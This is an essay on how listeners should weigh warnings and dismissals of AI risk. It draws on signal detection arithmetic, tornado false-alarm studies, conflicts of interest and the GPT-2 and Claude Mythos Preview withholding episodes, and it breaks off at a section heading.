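The warner has the same skill in every row, but the warnings become weaker evidence as the stakes rise. Someone who thinks a miss would be 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should warn about most harmless cases, and so will warn almost all the time despite having good evidence.

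Whether the warner is more useful than the rock also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the 10,000 cases, the warner with the 95% hit rate raises 1,980 false alarms and misses 5 dangers, while the rock misses all 100. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the rock would be a much better adviser. The warner is better once a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

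The rule also explains how two people can read the evidence the same way and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose both put the chance that an AI system will cause serious harm at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. One thinks a miss would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and warns. The other thinks it would be 20 times as bad, and doesn't. A listener who hears only the verdicts will think they disagree about how likely the harm is, when they disagree only about how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm. Stating their probabilities would prevent this confusion and let listeners apply their own thresholds.

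### The smoke detector principle

People put up with smoke detectors that go off over burnt toast because missing a fire would be much worse. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this reasoning to explain why pain, anxiety, coughing and vomiting often seem excessive. These responses usually do the body little harm compared with what they can prevent, so a well-regulated body should often produce them when there is no danger.

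In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while a lion attack does harm equal to losing 10,000 calories. The animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. The odds rule gives the same threshold. Running uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so failing to run from a real one loses an extra 9,900. Odds of 100 to 9,900 are a probability of 1%.

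Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms. That is true only of noises right at the threshold, since noises that sound more like a lion will come from lions more often. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same arithmetic to people. If a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack.

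Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, studied a similar trade-off for volcanoes. Mount Ontake in Japan erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people. They estimate that forecasts based on seismic data could have reduced the losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms, if the authorities had acted on each alert. The false alarms would have caused fairly small losses because the main precaution was to close the trails and the summit for a while.

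But Ontake also shows the limit of the smoke detector principle. Closing the summit permanently would have saved the same people without any knowledge of the volcano, and one eruption is not enough to show that the alerts distinguished dangerous days from safe ones. There is better evidence that forecasts can do this at Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand, where Ardid and colleagues had five eruptions to test them on. A model tailored to that volcano had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a simple measure of seismic activity.

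High stakes can justify a low threshold for warning, but they aren't evidence that a warner can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. The owner of a detector that went off at random could also defend it by pointing out how terrible fires are. If 1% of cases are dangerous and a miss does 270 times as much harm as a false alarm, the prior odds of 1 to 99 already justify a precaution, so someone who warns about every case adds nothing to the decision. Someone who argues that even a 1% chance of human extinction justifies expensive AI safety measures may be right, but the argument depends on the 1% figure and on how the harm of extinction compares with the expense of the measures. A listener can assess it without believing the speaker is good at identifying dangerous systems.

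Nesse also notes that better information allows fewer false alarms without reducing safety. A warner whose evidence improves should therefore be able to warn more selectively, unless the stakes have also risen.

### Whether people stop listening

So far, wasted precaution has been the only harm counted against a false alarm. If false alarms also lead people to ignore later warnings, they do more harm, and the threshold for warning should be higher. The best field evidence on this "cry-wolf effect" comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, close to Sergeant Finley's 72% in 1884. Researchers call this share the false alarm ratio, which differs from the false alarm rate.

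*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Because longer warning times had a benefit of about the same size, Simmons and Sutter doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

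These are large effects, but the study measured casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people how they had responded, in telephone interviews within about a month of 17 severe weather events. When a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person took any protective action were about 18% lower. The link was stronger for taking shelter, but the researchers describe the simple correlations as very weak and urge caution. Only 11% of sampled households responded. The study also covered only 17 local areas, so other differences between those areas could explain the pattern.

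It is also unclear how the ratio could have influenced people who didn't know it. About 65% of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they took action.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States in total. On average, participants thought that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, when the true average was about 87%. The true false-alarm ratio in participants' counties did not predict whether they reported taking protective action. The estimated odds of acting were 3% to 6% higher for each ten-point increase in the ratio, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The 18% fall in the telephone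 study is well outside this margin of error, so the two studies conflict. Both relied on people's own accounts of what they did.

In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 58% of participants said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings after a false alarm, but 44% said they would be more critical of them. When no tornado appeared, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no increase in anger.

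When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning given without good reason. A warner who can show the evidence behind a failed warning may therefore lose less trust than one who can't, although neither definition predicted whether people took action.

A warner can also lose trust by staying quiet. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey to study how people judged the accuracy of tornado warnings. People who thought the system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. The errors included missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so a warner who raises the threshold for warning to protect their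 reputation may damage it by missing a real danger.

Repeated failures of a single alarm can have a much more obvious effect. Nautilus describes how the mayor of Carnation drove to the town's evacuation site each time its alarm sounded, and nobody else came. Overall, the tornado studies suggest that a cry-wolf effect is possible but not inevitable, and that its size is uncertain. Applying them to AI requires further caution, because tornado warnings come from one official agency and following them usually means taking shelter briefly. Governments or companies that follow AI warnings, which come from many competing speakers, may have to give up valuable technology for years.

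### Early alarms and stronger systems

Some false alarms may not count as mistakes. In "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument", Scott Alexander imagines someone taking increasing doses of an experimental drug. A friend warns that 100 mg might not be safe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg. Each dose is harmless, so the drug taker calls the friend a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The friend had said only that each dose might be dangerous, and the safe doses did not show that a larger one would be safe.

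Alexander applies the same reasoning to AI systems trained with increasing amounts of computation. Suppose people warned about systems trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, and both proved safe. Alexander argues that this wouldn't justify ignoring a third warning, about 10^25, because a danger that appears only above some level of capability would produce the same record.

Whether the earlier warnings failed depends on how confident they were. If a warner gave each of three systems a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of three harmless outcomes was 0.95³, or about 86%, so the record hardly counts against that warner. If the warner gave each system a 90% chance, the chance of three harmless outcomes was only 0.1%, so the record counts heavily against the warner.

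Safe results can also lower the overall chance of catastrophe while raising the chance that the next step will be catastrophic. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will become catastrophic at one of the next ten tenfold increases in computation, with each increase equally likely, and a 50% chance that it won't at any of them. The first increase then has a 5% chance of being catastrophic. After three safe increases, the chance that any of the rest will be catastrophic has fallen to 41%, but the chance for the fourth has risen to 5.9%. After nine safe increases, both figures are 9.1%. The safe record is therefore some evidence against the danger, as the skeptic says, but the warner is right that it doesn't show the next system will be safe.

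Risk increases at the next step if we assume that the danger has a threshold in the remaining range. If each new system instead carried the same unknown risk, as repeated flights of one aircraft design roughly do, every safe result would lower the estimated risk of the next system. Skeptics and warners can therefore agree about the record of earlier AI systems and still disagree about whether a new system is similar enough for that record to apply.

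People often cite OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as an early alarm. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 because people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. This was a tentative warning about misuse, so it is very weak evidence about the accuracy of confident warnings of AI catastrophe.

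In *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, Thickstun recalls the company's 2019 warning about GPT-2 while urging doubt about its 2026 story. Even if the 2019 warning was entirely mistaken, that mistake is little evidence about what AI agents could do seven years later, because GPT-2 was a far weaker system.

Critics of Alexander's argument reply that it could excuse a warner forever. They ask how many safe doses the drug taker would have to survive before the friend admitted that the drug was harmless. Alexander also discusses people who predicted every year that Fidel Castro would soon die, and were wrong until he did. Actuarial tables show how likely a man of a given age is to die within a year, and if Castro had lived to 150, everyone would have had to consider that the tables were wrong. There are no such tables for AI, and it isn't even clear whether the relevant scale is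 time, computing power or something else.

This objection is correct about a warner who never says that any system is safe and never gives a probability. Their hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%, and no run of harmless systems can count against their warnings. But a warner can avoid this problem by naming some probably safe systems in advance, or by giving a different probability for each system. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* reports no known case of AI safety advocates crying wolf over earlier GPT models. If they did stay quiet about those models, that is some evidence that they can tell safe systems from dangerous ones. A dated statement that the models were safe would be better evidence, because people also stay quiet about systems they have never examined.

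## Motives, audiences and what a speaker would have said anyway

Both warning about AI and dismissing the warnings can bring a speaker customers, donations, readers or favourable laws. People who notice this often answer "they would say that", meaning the speaker would have said it even if it were false. That is a claim about probabilities, so we can use the odds rule to work out how much it should matter.

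### What an interest does to a likelihood ratio

Speakers are more likely to make a statement when they have an interest in making it, whether or not it is true. Take the earlier source with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, whose warnings have a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose it starts to profit from alarm and now warns in half of the cases it would otherwise have dismissed. It used to dismiss 40% of real dangers and 90% of harmless cases, so its hit rate rises by 20 points to 80%, and its false alarm rate by 45 points to 55%. The likelihood ratio of its warnings falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.45.

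The source now dismisses 20% of real dangers and 45% of harmless cases, half as many of each as before, so the likelihood ratio for a dismissal is still 0.44. A statement that serves the speaker's interest loses most of its weight, but one against that interest keeps its full weight.

An interest can also lower a source's threshold for warning. If the same source accepts weaker evidence until it warns about half of all harmless cases, its hit rate rises to 93.8%, with its skill unchanged (a d′ of about 1.53). A dismissal from this source is then stronger evidence than one from a disinterested source, because only very reassuring facts would lead it to dismiss a danger. The table keeps the 5% prior.

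| Source | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Warns in half the cases it would have dismissed | 80% | 55% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| Warns on weaker evidence | 93.8% | 50% | 9.0% | 0.65% |

A speaker's interests can distort opinions they sincerely hold. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defendants regularly hire for one type of lawsuit, and whose future work depends on testifying strongly in the current case. The listener's calculation is the same for a liar and a sincere but biased speaker, because it depends only on how often each would make the statement if it were false.

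### Company money in drug research

Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues as evidence that interests distort testimony. The study looked at research reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for reports sponsored by drug companies.

These figures would suggest that company money removed about 87% of the unfavourable conclusions if both kinds of sponsor had studied the same drugs, but companies choose which drugs to study. Suppose 380 of 1,000 drugs deserve an unfavourable report, and the companies, which know their products well, pay for studies of all 620 good drugs but only 33 of the bad ones. Honest researchers would then reach unfavourable conclusions about 33 of 653 drugs, which is also 5%.

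Of the two explanations, bias lowers the likelihood ratio of a favourable report, while choosing better drugs raises the prior probability that the drug is good and doesn't change the ratio. A reader who sees only 38% and 5% can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separates the effect of sponsorship from the choice of drugs by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it faced the same competitors without that sponsorship. Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker ones for comparison,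 so sponsorship and the choice of drugs both contribute to the raw gap, at least for psychiatric drugs.

Most of the 49% came from selective publication. Trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had skewed observable features of the trials' design, such as length or dose. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them. Each published trial could therefore be accurate while the published record as a whole misled doctors. An AI company can mislead the public in the same way by publishing only its most alarming test results or only its most reassuring ones.

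### Who gains from which statement

A carmaker that says its brakes may fail is clearly speaking against its interest, but it is harder to tell whether an AI company's warning is. A company that says its new system could break into banks is also telling customers that the system is powerful, and it may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But the warning may also frighten customers, attract lawsuits or bring restrictions on the company itself.

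A listener who doesn't know whether a speaker gains from raising alarm or from playing it down should average the hit rates and the false alarm rates separately, then divide, rather than average the likelihood ratios. Suppose a company is equally likely to be one that profits from alarm, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 55%, or one that suppresses half of its honest warnings, with rates of 30% and 5%. If the listener knew the company was the second kind, its warning would have a likelihood ratio of 6. Without that knowledge, the average rates are 55% and 30%, and the ratio is only 1.83, because most warnings would come from the kind of company that profits from alarm.

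Favourable rules are far from guaranteed. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), in June 2026 Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI updated its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. That model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios found no clear reason for the difference in treatment. If Anthropic had hoped its warnings would win it an advantage over OpenAI, they had not done so by then. But plans can fail, so this is weak evidence about its motives.

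AI safety groups depend on donors who think the danger is serious, so a group that announced the danger had passed would be arguing for its own closure. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to improve its funding prospects, especially when talking to outsiders. A layperson will have trouble detecting this, because the other experts they might ask share the bias. A safety group's statement that some AI system is harmless goes against this incentive, so it deserves particular attention.

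Skeptics have interests too. Some write for subscribers who pay for confident debunking, and some industries have funded doubt, as tobacco companies did about smoking. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said at a conference that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing a different approach, so the statement helps promote the company. But LeCun was saying much the same at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so the new company can't be the whole explanation.

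Some interests are personal. Casey Newton's newsletter, Platformer, covered the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, which opens by disclosing that the writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.

Goldman argues that when two experts disagree and only one has a distorting interest, a layperson with no other evidence can reasonably trust the other more. When both have such interests, the layperson can still favor the expert whose interest is clearly smaller. Nearly every prominent speaker in the AI debate has something to gain, so pointing out that one of them does will rarely settle a disagreement.

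### Wanting to look accurate

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, prove that a speaker who has no money at stake and wants only to be known as a good judge usually won't report honestly. ("Cheap talk" is economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make.) In their model, an expert privately sees some evidence and makes a report. An evaluator later learns the truth and compares the report with it to judge how good the expert's information was. The expert chooses the report with the best expected effect on their reputation.

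The simplest case has two possible states, here "dangerous" and "harmless", and evidence that points to one or the other. If the experts' evidence points the right way 70% of the time on average, they will report it honestly only when the prior probability of danger is between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, they do better by reporting what everyone already expects.

Suppose the prior is 5% and an expert sees evidence of danger. The probability of danger rises to:

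(0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 10.9%

The expert now puts the danger at 10.9%, more than twice the prior, but "harmless" still has an 89% chance of proving correct. An expert who wants to look accurate will therefore say "harmless" whether the evidence was alarming or reassuring, and the listener learns nothing from the answer. At this prior, such experts will report honestly only if their evidence is right at least 95% of the time. An expert who cared about preventing harm would warn at 10.9% if a miss was more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Concern for reputation can therefore keep experts from giving warnings that the smoke detector principle would justify.

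*Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version, allows evidence of any strength, but the expert can still credibly convey only which way the evidence points, not how strong it is. This model predicts something like a public debate in which people are either "worried" or "not worried".

Experts can also have a reason to move away from the expected answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider experts who know their own ability. If the audience expects these experts to state their overall belief, they have an incentive to exaggerate it, because better-informed people tend to hold more extreme beliefs. A person asked on stage for the probability of AI catastrophe is in a similar position.

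Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, participants were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and when evaluators assumed that reporters were always truthful. Other features of the participants' behaviour did not fit the standard theory.

These results all depend on the evaluator eventually learning the truth. With AI catastrophe, the audience may have to judge the speaker by its own opinions for decades. In Bovens and Hartmann's model of unreliable sources, a speaker then gains trust by saying what the audience already believes. In the earlier example, where the listener put the chance of danger at 5%, a warning cut trust in the speaker from 50% to 9%, and a dismissal raised it to 66%. For an audience that puts the chance at 90%, a warning raises trust from 50% to 64%, and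 a dismissal cuts it to 17%. A skeptic with skeptical readers and a warner with worried ones can therefore both gain trust for years by repeating themselves, and either will lose trust by saying the opposite.

### Which arguments reach the listener

Selection also affects which arguments people hear. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued this in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post about his unease with very high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, such as 80% by 2070. He thinks a small, intelligent community has spent much time producing convincing arguments for the danger, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against it.

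Sempere quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this with Christian apologetics. More people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so the defenders have a ready answer to each common objection and sincerely feel that they are winning. Someone who thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is one in a million has little reason to spend years improving the case against it. Sempere adds that, according to advocates, each newcomer has a different objection. An experienced advocate can answer these one at a time and will usually win each conversation, but the objections might look more serious if somebody collected and developed them all.

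Suppose a determined search would turn up thirty respectable arguments for AI catastrophe whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Then hearing thirty has a likelihood ratio of 1, so by the odds rule it leaves the listener's odds unchanged, even if the listener can't find a fault in any of them. This applies only to the number of arguments, not to a proof the listener can check.

One fair reply to Sempere is that people have been attacking the case for AI catastrophe for years, though often in short articles, and each further year is less likely to turn up a decisive objection that everyone missed. Another is that social pressure favors skepticism in most workplaces and families, where worrying about AI catastrophe can make someone sound foolish. Selection effects are a good reason to distrust an impression that one side has all the arguments, but we can't tell from them which side is right.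 Sempere himself still puts the chance of catastrophe at about 10%.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two AI companies have withheld a model and announced that it was too dangerous to release, and critics called both announcements marketing. The first model was GPT-2. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it was withholding GPT-2 and releasing a much smaller model.

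Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summed up the mostly negative reaction of academic language researchers, who said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of obstructing science, in a post that Packt Hub reproduces. Eric Jang, another researcher, replied that the experiment would be worthwhile even if it only got the field to discuss misuse.

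OpenAI sought attention. It briefed selected journalists in advance, though The Next Web calls that normal practice. It also wanted to start a discussion about misuse, according to a retrospective by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A company can't start a public discussion without publicity, so evidence that OpenAI wanted publicity fits both its critics' account and its own.

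OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) still described a research community split between "smart precaution" and "publicity stunt". The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) reports that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model in November. That is some evidence against the danger, but not much, because the public had only had weaker versions until then, and machine-written propaganda is hard to trace.

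The second warning was more specific. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a group of companies and organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software first.

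In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier called the Mythos announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked on reporters. Yann LeCun was harsher. According to Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, he wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" in response to the AI security company Aisle, which had said that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. Schneier thought Anthropic was good at publicity, while LeCun thought it had fooled itself, which would make the warning sincere.

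Evidence arrived within weeks, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in a May 22 update that the company and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The figures for open-source software are more useful because outsiders did most of the checking. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating, so the model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity.

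The same update cites results from outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose which results to mention, and the same kind of selection inflated the drug results. But these organisations could have contradicted a false account, and a model with ordinary abilities would have been very unlikely to produce such results.

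In June, Schneier accepted that the project was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous. But in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he still called it "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic counted 75 fixes for 530 serious flaws it had reported to software maintainers. It explained that maintainers were overloaded and that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws before disclosure had barely begun. It promised more detail once fixes were in wide use.

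Mythos appears from the tests to have been ahead in April, but not for long. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, and by June OpenAI's updated version was slightly ahead on the test of known flaws. This weakens the advertisement for Mythos but not the warning, because if several companies' models, or even small cheap ones, can find these flaws, attackers will have more ways to get one.

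OpenAI also restricted its version to approved defenders. This supports the warning, since a rival could have embarrassed Anthropic by releasing a similar model to everyone. The support is modest because OpenAI has the same interest in seeming to own something dangerous, and because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it had started an invitation-only programme for its more capable cybersecurity models in February, before the Mythos announcement.

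The critics quoted on GPT-2 (Chollet and Anandkumar) differed from those quoted on Mythos (Schneier and LeCun), so these statements can't show whether any one critic would call every company warning marketing. Schneier's view of the publicity didn't change between April and June, but that view was not a claim that the danger was false. On April 17, ten days after the launch, Schneier and Lie wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that each release of such a model would put the world "at the edge of another precipice". They objected to a private company making that choice. Counting Schneier as a skeptic about the danger because of the words "PR play" would misread him.

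### Finding out what the speaker would have said

A listener can't observe whether Anthropic would have issued the same warning if Mythos had been harmless, but there are three practical ways to estimate it.

One test is to look for a case where the speaker reached the opposite conclusion. Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.7 to the public while it withheld Mythos Preview, so it does not treat every new model as too dangerous to sell. Similarly, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. A skeptic can pass the test by naming an AI danger that they take seriously. The exception should be one that the speaker's own audience would dislike, because anyone can name an easy exception to look fair-minded.

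Another check is to ask whether the speaker said in advance what would change their mind. Like trial registration, this makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. Sempere suggests he could learn by making predictions and seeing which ways of thinking produce the best forecasts of AI progress. He also admits that distrusting how arguments are selected may have left him unable to learn from the arguments themselves. Anthropic said in May that it would release models like Mythos to the public once it had much stronger safeguards. That condition is useful but vague, since Anthropic would decide when the safeguards were strong enough.

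The remaining test is whether the speaker has ever changed their verdict, and in which direction. OpenAI released GPT-2 after nine months without strong evidence of misuse. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its new model with safeguards, and kept Mythos 5 restricted. Both companies relaxed a restriction when circumstances changed, but both also had reasons to want their product in use. A change of mind is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a safety group withdraws an alarm or a skeptic tells loyal readers that a warning was right.

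Withholding a product can also be more informative than talking about its dangers, because the company gives up sales. A company that would lose a great deal by restricting a harmless model is less likely to do it for publicity. The argument fails if the company could not have sold the model widely anyway, for instance because it lacked the computing power to run it for millions of customers.

These tests all concern what a speaker says and does. Guesses about motives are much less reliable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns about AI while building it. Asked about him, LeCun's only explanations were that Amodei was dishonest or morally corrupt, or had a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. Amodei might instead believe that others will build dangerous AI anyway, and that it is better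 for cautious people to be at the front. He could be wrong about this without being dishonest, and all of these motives would produce the same public behaviour.

Motives are also easy to invent after the fact. Critics could have called Anthropic greedy if it had released Mythos to everyone, and they could accuse it of seeking publicity when it held the model back. Warners can do the same to LeCun, who has worked at different times for a large AI company and for a competitor of the language-model companies. An explanation that would have fitted either choice gives a listener no reason to revise the likelihood ratio.

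## When many voices count as one

Warnings about AI risk and dismissals of it often come with a list of names. An open letter with a thousand signatures is far stronger evidence than one person's opinion if the signers reached their views separately. But if 999 of them signed because they trusted the first, the letter may be only slightly stronger evidence than the first signer's opinion alone.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as accurate as the guru, so a rule that gives weight to every accurate person would count each of them. Goldman finds this fault in a model by the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who all picked it up uncritically is no better than hearing it from one.

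### Goldman's proof

Suppose Ann warns of a danger and Ben then warns of it too. Write A for Ann's warning, B for Ben's, and D, as before, for "the danger is real". Goldman's proof, which applies to any two people who believe the same claim, starts with the likelihood ratio for Ann's warning alone:

P(A | D) ÷ P(A | not D)

The ratio for both warnings together is:

P(A and B | D) ÷ P(A and B | not D)

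The chance that both warn is the chance that Ann warns, multiplied by the chance that Ben warns given that Ann has. The ratio for both warnings is therefore:

[P(A | D) ÷ P(A | not D)] × [P(B | A and D) ÷ P(B | A and not D)]

The left-hand bracket is Ann's ratio. The right-hand bracket is everything Ben adds, and it compares how often he joins Ann when she is right with how often he joins her when she is wrong. If he follows her blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the bracket is 1 and his warning adds no evidence.

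Even if Ben repeats only 80% of Ann's warnings, or 40%, the bracket is still 1 as long as the percentage is the same for her correct warnings and her false alarms. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. So a few disagreements between two people don't prove that either is thinking independently. Ben's agreement with Ann supports her warning only if he is more likely to agree when the danger is real than when it is not. If he is less likely to, his agreement is a reason to doubt her.

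Ann and Ben are conditionally independent if they agree only because each responds separately to the facts. In that case P(B | A and D) is the same as P(B | D), and the same holds when the danger is not real. We can still learn something about Ben's verdict from Ann's. Two people who are each right five times out of six, with separate errors, will agree on a yes-or-no question about 72% of the time, so frequent agreement is not in itself a sign of copying.

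### What a second voice adds

Suppose Ann and Ben each have an 80% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate, so a warning from either has a likelihood ratio of 4. Out of 100 real dangers and 100 harmless cases, Ann warns about 80 real dangers and 20 harmless cases. If Ben judges separately, he also warns about 64 of those 80 real dangers and 4 of those 20 harmless cases. The combined ratio is 64 ÷ 4, or 16.

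If Ben copies Ann half the time and otherwise judges for himself, they both warn about 40 + 32 = 72 of the real dangers and 10 + 2 = 12 of the harmless cases, for a ratio of 6. The table starts from a 5% chance of danger.

| How Ben decides | Both warn, of 100 real dangers | Both warn, of 100 harmless cases | Combined ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges for himself | 64 | 4 | 16 | 46% |
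| Copies Ann a tenth of the time | 65.6 | 5.6 | 11.7 | 38% |
| Copies Ann half the time | 72 | 12 | 6 | 24% |
| Always copies Ann | 80 | 20 | 4 | 17% |
| Repeats 40% of Ann's warnings at random | 32 | 8 | 4 | 17% |

Two separate judges are valuable mainly because they rarely make the same mistake, and even a little copying greatly weakens that protection. When Ben copies Ann a tenth of the time, he joins her on only slightly more of her correct warnings but on 40% more of her false alarms.

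Listeners usually don't know whether Ben copied. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners should assume he didn't unless they have reason to think otherwise, because we may treat a factor we know nothing about as irrelevant. A layperson could then count the experts on each side. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other, and that a layperson can know this.

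Goldman's reply seems right to methodical listeners for another reason: a small suspicion of copying matters more as the list grows. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that everyone on a list judged separately and a 10% chance that everyone copied Ann. Each person has the same rates as before, and all of them warn. With four people, the ratio is about 21, compared with 256 if the listener were certain they judged separately. With twenty people, it falls to 4.5, hardly more than the ratio for Ann's warning alone. Twenty separate judges with an 80% hit rate would all warn about a real danger only 1% of the time, so when all twenty warn, copying is the more likely explanation. This calculation works only if the listener knows what everyone in the group said. The people on an open letter always agree, because the organisers leave out anyone who refused to sign.

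### Agreement without contact

People can also share errors without meeting. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say a certain chicken is male, an observer should be 90% confident, as if only one of them had spoken. If one other person uses a different method that is also 90% reliable and says the chicken is female, the observer should be undecided.

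AI researchers who all draw the same conclusion from the same test can't provide stronger evidence than the test itself. If the test gives alarming results for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones, an alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 4, however many researchers read it correctly. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result was misread, but raising the ratio above 4 requires a different test.

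Goldman describes two ways Ben could provide additional evidence. He could bypass Ann, for instance by running his own experiment, or he could listen to her reasons, think of objections she had missed and find that those objections fail. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, similarly distinguishes accepting a colleague's word from assessing a colleague's argument, and argues that agreement is a better guide to truth when experts don't just take each other's word. For this reason, a doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis even if she thinks it is probably right. Likewise, an AI researcher who is persuaded by a warner's argument isn't necessarily just taking the warner's word. But people who assess the same argument separately may all miss the same flaw, so they usually provide less evidence than people who start from different facts.

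### Followers who choose well

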